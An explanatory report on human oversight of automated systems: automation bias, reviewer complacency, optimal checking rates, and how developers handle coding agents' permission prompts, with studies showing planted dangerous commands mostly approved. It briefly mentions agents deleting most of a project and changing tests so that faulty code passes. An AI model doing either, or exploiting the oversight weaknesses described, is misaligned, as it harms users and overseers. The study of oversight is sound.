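The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the images, because each radiologist saw the correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists. Experience may not help with omissions. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced professional pilots were more susceptible to them.

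An AI system that is usually right can still make radiologists better on average. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes a study in which 15 physicians assessed 900 breast lesions on ultrasound. With AI support, their average score for telling malignant from benign lesions rose from 0.83 to 0.87, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement between physicians also rose, from 0.54 to 0.68. More agreement is good when the AI is right, but a second reader is less useful when both readers have seen the same wrong suggestion.

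Advice from a language model comes with fluent reasoning, which might make it easier to check than a bare rating, or only more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. The other could consult advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was more than 20 percentage points lower in the second group. All the physicians had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

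Researchers at the Wharton business school use the term "cognitive surrender" for a more complete kind of reliance, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, reports three experiments that tested this with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than unaided people when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong.

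Many of the participants gave up answers they could have worked out without a chatbot. It is less clear whether "surrender" is a fair word for this. Someone who has found a chatbot right nineteen times out of twenty can sensibly accept its answer to a low-stakes puzzle. The experiment measures the harm from relying on bad advice, but not how much reliance would have been reasonable. Loan officers and their employers also have to judge how much to rely on software, and that becomes harder as the software gets better.

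### Why a more reliable system may get less attention

A common argument holds that complacency follows from reliability itself, whoever the reviewer is. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A reviewer has limited attention, and checking the system competes with her other work.
2. She moves her attention towards tasks where it makes a difference.
3. The more reliable the system is, the less often a check finds anything.
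4. So as the system improves, she checks it less.
5. She therefore catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine alternated.

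A second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports the premise about competing work. When people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. Giving a bank's reviewers no other duties might still not keep them accurate for long, because Mackworth's watchers had no other duties and began to miss more after half an hour.

Eye-tracking studies fit the idea that attention moves elsewhere. Merritt and colleagues describe several in which operators who missed the automation's failures had looked less at that part of the screen. Other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the display, but this didn't solve the problem. People can have a task directly in front of them and still attend to their other work.

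The claim that reliability leads to less checking is less well supported. In the 1993 experiment, constant reliability was harmful even when the routine was constantly poor. This suggests that people relax when a system is predictable, not only when it is good. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working by hand. So the level of reliability probably matters, but it doesn't fully explain why people check less.

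The argument also seems to require that people know roughly how reliable the system is, but Skitka's students underestimated their aid. It announced 94% of events, while their average guess was 81%, and they still missed two in five of the events it didn't announce. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. People may put less effort into a job they share with a machine, much as they do when they share it with a colleague, however reliable they think the machine is.

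Even if all five steps hold, more errors do not necessarily get through. Suppose the bank's officer reads every file and catches 75% of the 300 errors, so that 75 reach applicants. The bank then improves its software until it makes only 30 errors a month. If the officer responds by no longer reading the files, all 30 errors reach applicants, which is still fewer than before. But if the bank assumes that he still catches 75%, it will wrongly expect only seven or eight. A more reliable system can therefore be safer even when its reviewer becomes inattentive, but it is less safe than the bank would estimate by multiplying the new error rate by the reviewer's old miss rate.

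### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that the argument shows at most that people check reliable systems less. To call them complacent, one must also show that they check too little. If a system almost never fails and each look at it takes time from other work, looking rarely is the right policy. An operator who follows that policy perfectly will still miss the occasional failure that happens between looks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. One has to calculate how often the operator should have looked and compare that with how often she did.

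They also thought the word "complacency" unfair. "So-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The article also reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification in British investigators' data on accidents and near misses among railway track workers since 2005, appearing in 75% of them. Aerossurance wonders whether investigators sometimes used it as a convenient label. If investigators see only the cases in which something went wrong, every skipped check will look to them like a bad decision.

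A bank can work out an optimal rate if it knows how likely an error is, what an error costs and what a check costs. Suppose that checking a file takes €4 of an officer's time, that a wrong decision costs the bank €200, and that the officer catches 75% of the errors he sees. A check is worthwhile when

probability of an error × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of a check

For a flagged application, the left-hand side is 0.36 × 0.75 × €200, or €54, so the officer should read it. For an unflagged one, it is 0.0126 × 0.75 × €200, or €1.89. Reading an unflagged application costs more than twice what it saves, so an officer who doesn't read them is following the best policy at these prices.

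This treats each error as a separate accident. Software can also develop a fault that persists, for example when an update makes it misread every payslip in a new format. Checks then have a further benefit, because finding one wrong decision stops all the later ones. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 at each decision that such a fault begins, and that every decision is then wrong until a check reveals it. If the officer checks every *n*th decision, a fault will spoil about *n*/2 decisions before he finds it. With *c* for the cost of a check, *q* for the chance that a fault begins and *L* for the cost of a wrong decision,

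cost per decision = c/n + q × L × n/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer, and the other rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2c / (q × L)) = √(8 / 0.02) = 20

The officer should check one decision in 20, at a total cost of 40 cents per decision. Checking one in 100 would cost €1.04 per decision, and checking all of them just over €4. By this standard, an officer is complacent if he checks one in 100 but not if he checks one in 20, although each fault will still produce about ten wrong decisions before he notices it. If the bank makes faults a hundred times rarer, the best rate falls to one in 200, a tenth of what it was. Someone who saw only the officer's log might well conclude from this drop that he had become careless.

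The answer depends heavily on whose losses count. The applicant with the gap in her payslips might lose €5,000 by borrowing elsewhere. If that figure replaces the €200, the officer should check one decision in four for persistent faults. Checking a single unflagged file would also save about €47, so he ought to read them all. His current habits are therefore diligent if only the bank's losses count, but complacent if the applicants' losses do. Moray and Inagaki are right that a charge of complacency needs a stated rate of checking, but setting that rate requires deciding how much a mistake matters to the people it harms.

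Researchers have applied this approach to flight simulators. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a simulation with one automated task and used it to reassess data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas people made complacent by reliable automation should get worse. Unlike in the bank example, the best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, so a rate calculated for one job can't be assumed to suit another.

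Some professional advice calls for a checking rate of 100%. Elnaeem recommends that sonographers, the specialists who take ultrasound images, verify every AI output, including each automatic measurement. This can be consistent with the arithmetic, because glancing at where the software placed its markers takes little effort, and a plausible but wrong number may stay in a patient's record for years. Checking all of a bank's 9,500 unflagged loans would be harder to justify if only the bank's own costs mattered.

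The calculation also has a practical weakness, because it depends on the probability of an error, which the officer learns mainly by checking. If he stops checking because past checks found nothing, he will be slow to discover that an update has changed the error rate. A low rate of checking can be right, but if he checks nothing, he loses the evidence that would show when he needs to check more.

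### What training, warnings and explanations change

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it.

Skitka tested more specific remedies on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Skitka told some students only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

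Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Neither the on-screen reminder nor a second person made a measurable difference. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies changed that. In the pairs, the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might still help.

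It makes sense that training would help more with commission errors, because an instruction on the screen can remind a trained person of the lesson, while nothing prompts them to check for an omission. This is a problem for exception-only review, where the most important errors arrive without a signal. Accountability may do more than a warning. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance.

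Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce complacency. Merritt and colleagues cite research suggesting that complacency is more likely when a reliable aid doesn't explain its behaviour. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can only help a reviewer catch an error if it includes something to compare with the file. The loan officer could spot the mistake about parental leave if the explanation were "Employment gap of seven months, treated as unemployment", whereas "High risk based on employment history" would only add a reason to agree.

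Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against prescribing training too readily. They argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss problems when an alerting system fails, and so lead organisations to the wrong remedy. A course on automation bias would not help an officer who misses errors because he has 25 seconds per file or because he cannot see the payslips. He needs more time or fewer files in the first case, and a different screen in the second.

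In the 1993 experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests another approach. Rather than make its software less reliable, a bank can plant known errors among the files so that a reviewer who looks carefully has something to find.

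## What people do when an AI agent asks for approval

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This is confirm-each review, done by people who never planned to be reviewers.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical approval request. A user told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in the file foo, one folder above the project. Codex asked for approval to run a one-line script that checks that the file exists, stops with an error message if it doesn't, makes the replacement with the editing program sed, and then searches the file for both words. One option was to approve the script and not be asked about that sed command again.

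The script changes one word in one file, but the prompt shows only the script, so the user has to work out the effect herself. She must read the script, notice that the file is outside the project, and decide whether she wanted this change and whether she could undo it. She should also consider that choosing "don't ask again" could let the agent run the same sed command on her other files without her approval.

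Shorter requests can be harder to judge. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves running whatever code setup.py contains. Zhong and colleagues also imagine an agent that asks to run "cargo build", a routine command for compiling a program, on a project with a malicious component. During the build, the component reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Even an attentive user would find nothing wrong with the prompt, because the danger is in files that it doesn't show.

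A loan officer or a code reviewer can examine a finished decision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that someone approving an agent's action has to predict its effects instead, often in the middle of other work. They also note that those effects may never appear in the code the agent delivers.

### What an approval rate can show

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, just 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything without looking. Claude Code's users approve a smaller share than either.

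In this example, users who refuse 3% of requests refuse 30 in every 1,000, so at least 29 of those refusals have nothing to do with danger. The agent may have misunderstood the task, or the user may have changed her mind. An approval rate therefore mostly measures how often an agent asks for something acceptable.

Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users click by reflex. It contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users reject with the 39% of Claude's plans that they reject. This shows that people are willing to refuse Claude, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, whereas she is unlikely to have strong views on how an agent lists the contents of a folder. The gap would be evidence of inattention only if commands deserved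 refusal about as often as plans.

### One dangerous command per tester

To measure attention, Anthropic planted permission requests that people should have refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the automated check that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's "auto mode".

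The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
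| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both the person and the check, 943 would have been stopped. Together they would have detected 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those that it let through, perhaps because the dangers it missed were harder for anyone to see. Six cases are too few to make the exact figure reliable, but the pattern is a reason not to multiply the two miss rates together as though a person and a program made their mistakes independently.

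It also matters what the check does when it finds something. Auto mode blocks the command, and Claude then usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the check had only flagged suspicious commands and left the decision to the testers, and they had answered exactly as they did, only the 137 commands that both the check and the testers caught would have been stopped. That is 13.0%, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. People would probably do better with an occasional, clearly marked warning than with one more ordinary prompt.

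Approval fatigue shows up in the results too. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Even at the start, testers did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer did at maximum fatigue. Fatigue may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why about five out of six people approved a dangerous command after seeing few other prompts, so more breaks would not have fixed that. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked quickly from the start.

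There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to working developers. The testers had no stake in the code and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Knowing they were in an evaluation may have made some more careful and led others to assume that nothing could go wrong. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could reflect a few vigilant people or a larger number who occasionally notice such commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. It gives no false-alarm rates for this test, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

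An experiment outside Anthropic had a similar result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The study compared approval of each action, review by a model, and policies that users wrote beforehand. The policies stopped the least overreach. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

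### Which requests people look at

Developers give some approval requests more attention than others. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Some 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). Most (77%) take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% take more care over requests they didn't expect.

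This makes sense as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. A developer who follows these rules would probably stop an agent that asked to delete her C drive, as one interviewee's agent did, but she would probably approve "cargo build".

People read permission requests less carefully as the requests become familiar. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the real share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and he or she "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Deadlines also make people less careful. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from a user's past approvals should not treat those approvals as preferences, because the user may have been tired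 or in a hurry.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% did so often or very often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

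Developers who had heard about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. The survey can't show which came first, and some developers may have learned about the risks because they had been careless.

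Approving without close review isn't always a mistake, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It may be reasonable for a familiar command in a project with backups. That justification is less convincing for the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, yet they reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

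These answers are all self-reported, and people are likely to overstate how attentive they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers were different people doing different work, but it is hard to believe that both figures describe the same behaviour.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users let an agent run commands without approving each one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a very broad rule that permitted either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. These figures, also from Anthropic, suggest that without an automated check, commands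 would often run with no check rather than be read by a person.

Anthropic compared how often harm occurred in real use with manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It used a model to grade how bad any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

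This comparison is observational, and users who chose different modes may have done different work. Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow this advice move their riskiest work into the manual group, which would then show more serious harm even if its reviewers were excellent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more trivial problems in auto mode, serious harm will make up a smaller share of its flagged sessions even if auto mode is no safer.

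User reports show that agents can cause harm both when they act without asking and when their prompts are unclear. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. They excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. In 105 of the reports, the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear; a few involved both. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

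Zhong and colleagues found a permanent loss in 40% of the cases where they could tell whether users had recovered from the damage. But user review was seldom the only failure. Model errors contributed to the incidents in 168 of the 290 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs the model's commands contributed to those in 218.

The reports can't show how much riskier it is to turn the prompts off. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of them. But if about a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as in Claude Code in June 2026, we would expect automatic approval to play a part in about a quarter of the reports even if the prompts gave no protection. The two figures come from different products and periods, so comparing them doesn't provide evidence that the prompts are useless.

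### From approving to watching

Users who stop approving each action may still be watching what the agent does. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Code usage data, found signs of this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

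Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

However, interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. Part of the increase follows almost automatically from turning off approval requests. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. Without those requests, she can stop it only by interrupting. Showing that experienced users intervene more would require counting refusals and interruptions together. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer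 beginners towards approval. Among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The reasons for interruptions are also mixed. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is hard to do without following the work. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and a user can stop a hung program without having followed its work. Sometimes the user had enough help to continue alone. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons on Anthropic's list, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers. Around two-thirds said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong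 direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of work steps. This figure has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, because an agent that is doing well needs no interruption. Without a count of the turns that went wrong, a 9% interruption rate could mean that users caught nearly all of them or missed most of them.

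Developers' own accounts suggest that they often watch agents only casually. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never set out to read its reasoning. Those who looked at the logs "eyeballed" them, or noticed only that a run was taking unusually long. Some had a good reason not to watch closely, because they had broken the work into small pieces before handing it over, so each run was short and they could check the result at the end. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and agents have changed a good deal since the interviews, so other developers may behave differently.

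More recent studies find that developers vary in how closely they watch their agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the one by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 40% let them run with little active monitoring. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents based on interviews with developers, includes waiting as a separate stage. While they wait, some developers supervise other agents and some do something unrelated. Unlike someone who approves each command before it runs, even a developer who never looks away can be too late to intervene, because a command can delete a folder before she has read the line showing it.

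### Reviewing the finished code

Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did their main check after the agent had finished. How strictly they checked depended on what was at stake. One developer who worked on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

They also described shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that passing tests guaranteed the code was correct. These shortcuts save time but fail when review is most needed, such as when an agent departs from its plan or changes a test so that faulty code passes. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that requesting a fix often meant reviewing everything again, since the agent might have altered other parts of the code.

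The best evidence on how such reviewing changes with experience comes from public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Most of the other reviews contained comments without a decision.) Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last.

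Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review, since the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Or they may have become used to approving and stopped looking closely, which is the explanation Yu and colleagues favour.

A general softening of standards doesn't explain the rise in approval of the agents' pull requests, because approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter either. Approval depended more on how many agent-written changes the person had already reviewed than on the date of the review. This is some evidence that reviewers became habituated, rather than that the agents' code improved over the year. The evidence is not strong, because each reviewer's count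 rises as the months pass, which makes the effects of count and date hard to separate.

Yu and colleagues' main argument is that the reviewers whose approvals increased most also cut back most on comments. They reason that people who only trusted the agents more would have approved more often but inspected the code as thoroughly as before. But fewer comments need not mean less careful reading, as at the software company that doubled its output. Better code would produce the same pattern, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The study shows that scrutiny became less visible, but it is unknown whether too many errors got through as a result.

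### Questions about intent and questions about effects

People seem most willing to object when an agent asks about what they want. They reject two plans in five, and they interrupt mostly to return an agent to the task they had in mind. When Claude stops to ask something, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops, compared with 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting). Users know their own preferences best, but they have no such advantage when an approval prompt requires them to judge what a script will do to their files.

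In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. These included reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely to open diffs in the first place.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that applies the idea to an agent's actions. The agent can run commands without asking, but YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The user then sees which files the agent modified, deleted or renamed, whatever script it used. YoloFS asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading an SSH key, because nobody can undo a leaked secret. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it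 and needed fewer answers from the user. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 YoloFS held the changes for the user to accept or reject.

Those results mainly concern the agents, and a person still has to spot the bad change in the list. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that showing people the effects of an action helps them review it more closely and make better decisions, rather than only making them more confident, but they leave this for future studies to test. An experiment like Anthropic's could do so by planting the same dangerous commands in two kinds of approval prompt, one that shows the command and one that shows which files it would change.

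## How cases are chosen for human review

YoloFS prompts the user about an SSH key because its designers decided in advance which actions need a person's attention. Every system that sends people only the exceptions depends on a similar choice.

### Five ways to define an exception

The simplest way to choose cases is by **fixed rules**. An insurer might send a reviewer every claim above €5,000, every decision it could not later reverse, and every case in a category where the law requires a human. A fixed rule applies however confident the software is, and an inspector can easily check whether the insurer followed it. But errors in claims below the limit can go unreviewed. If the software underpays 10,000 small claims by €40 each, the claimants lose €400,000 in total and no reviewer sees any of the claims. The rule also fails if the software misreads a €9,000 bill as €900, or if a dishonest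 claimant splits a large claim in two.

**Low confidence** is another common reason to flag a case. Health Imaging describes a system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) that refers an exam to a radiologist when it is not certain enough to rule out a suspicious finding. Its developers tested it on 1,193,197 past exams. This kind of rule flags cases that are hard for the software, but it cannot flag mistakes the software makes with high confidence. The woman whose parental leave looked like unemployment was refused in seconds because the software's confidence was high.

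Software can also flag **unfamiliar input**, meaning cases unlike those used to build it. This catches some confident mistakes, since a model can give high confidence scores even to unfamiliar cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation in Aberdeen in which the AI did not read 10.4% of the exams it received because they fell outside its intended use. Flagging unfamiliar input misses errors in cases that look ordinary, such as a payslip record with a seven-month gap, which looks ordinary whatever caused the gap.

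No rule can flag a case that never reaches the software. In GEMINI, an IT fault kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. This did no harm because two people read every scan anyway. A system that treated the absence of a flag as approval might have passed all those scans as normal.

**Disagreement** between two models can reveal a confident mistake if only one of them makes it. Suppose the claims office runs a second model that is also wrong on 2% of claims. If the two models' errors are independent, the second repeats only about 4 of the first model's 200 errors, and disagreement flags the other 98%. If the second repeats half of them, disagreement flags only the other half. Models trained on similar data are likely to share many errors.

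GEMINI, a breast screening study, sent exams for another human review when the AI recommended further tests but the routine readers had not. This happened in 1,345 exams. Reviewers called back 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Fewer than one flagged exam in 100 led to a cancer diagnosis, but the 11 cancers added about 10% to the 106 found by routine screening.

Finally, the person affected can **complain**. She may know something the bank's data doesn't show, such as why her payslips stopped, so her complaint can expose a mistake that every model makes. But complaints come only after the decision, and people rarely complain about errors in their favour, such as a loan they should not have got. Some people harmed by a wrong decision never learn that it was wrong or don't have the energy to fight it. Cigna, as noted above, expected 5% of patients to appeal.

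### Chow's rule

A bank that flags low-confidence decisions has to set a confidence threshold. C. K. Chow worked out how to set one in papers published in 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing.

Let *p* be the probability that the software's decision on a particular case is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Letting the decision through costs *pL* on average. Sending it to a reviewer who is always right costs *c*. The bank should therefore flag the case when

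p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of the errors she sees, a review costs *c* and still leaves an expected loss of (1 − *d*)*pL*. The threshold becomes

p > c / (d × L)

Chow's rule uses the same inequality that decided earlier whether an officer should read flagged or unflagged files, but applies it to each case separately. If a check costs €4, an error costs €200 and officers detect 75% of errors, as at the bank, a check is worth its cost when the probability of error is above 4/150, or 2.7%. The bank should therefore flag every decision on which the software's confidence is below 97.3%. If it also counts the €5,000 that a wrongly refused applicant might lose, it should flag every decision below about 99.9%.

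So the right threshold depends on costs as well as on the software, and a round number such as 90% needs a justification. The simpler rules are incomplete, because a limit on the amount uses only *L* and a single confidence threshold uses only *p*. If a wrong decision costs the full amount of a claim, a €50 claim with a 10% chance of error is not worth a €4 check, which would save only €3.75 on average. A €5,000 claim with a 1% chance of error is worth checking, because the check saves €37.50 on average.

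Chow's rule minimises total cost, which means accepting some errors. Given the bank's costs for reviews and errors, a decision with a 2% chance of being wrong goes out without human review.

### When confidence and accuracy differ

Chow's rule needs the true probability of an error, but the bank has only the software's estimate. A model is **calibrated** if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence are correct.

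An overconfident model might report 99% confidence when it is right 95% of the time. The bank's threshold is 97.3%, so these decisions go through without review, at an average loss of €10 each. Reviewing them would have cost an average of €6.50 each, with €4 for the check and €2.50 for errors the officer overlooks. An underconfident model might report 95% when it is right 99% of the time. The bank then spends an average of €4.50 per case on review and remaining errors, when letting the decisions through would have cost €2.

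If the bank knows how a sample of decisions turned out, it can correct the scale, for example by treating a reported 99% as 95%, but the correction may not last. GEMINI's AI vendor recommended recalibrating the system before the evaluation began, but time and governance constraints ruled this out, so the evaluators used thresholds from earlier data at the same site. At one of these thresholds, the AI recommended further tests for 14.6% of women, about an eighth more than the 13.0% expected from the earlier data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that chance or a software update on the X-ray machines may explain the increase.

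Even perfect calibration doesn't remove confident mistakes. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions with 99% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If 100 of the applicants have a gap for parental leave, the software could get 60 of those wrong and only 40 of the other 9,900. Its confidence would match its accuracy overall, even though it was right about only 40% of the applicants with that gap. No confidence threshold can separate the two groups, because every decision has the same score. The bank would have to look at parental leave separately, which it will do only if somebody suspects a problem.

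### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as equally good at every case. The learning-to-defer methods that Turan drew on can drop this assumption by estimating, for each case, how likely the software and the person are to be right. Call these probabilities *m* and *h*. Leaving the case to the software costs (1 − *m*)*L* on average, and giving it to the person costs *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*. The case should go to the person when

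(h − m) × L > c

If the formula didn't count the human time a review takes, each case would go to the person or the AI, whichever was more likely to be right. If the person never made mistakes, *h* would be 1 and the formula would reduce to Chow's rule.

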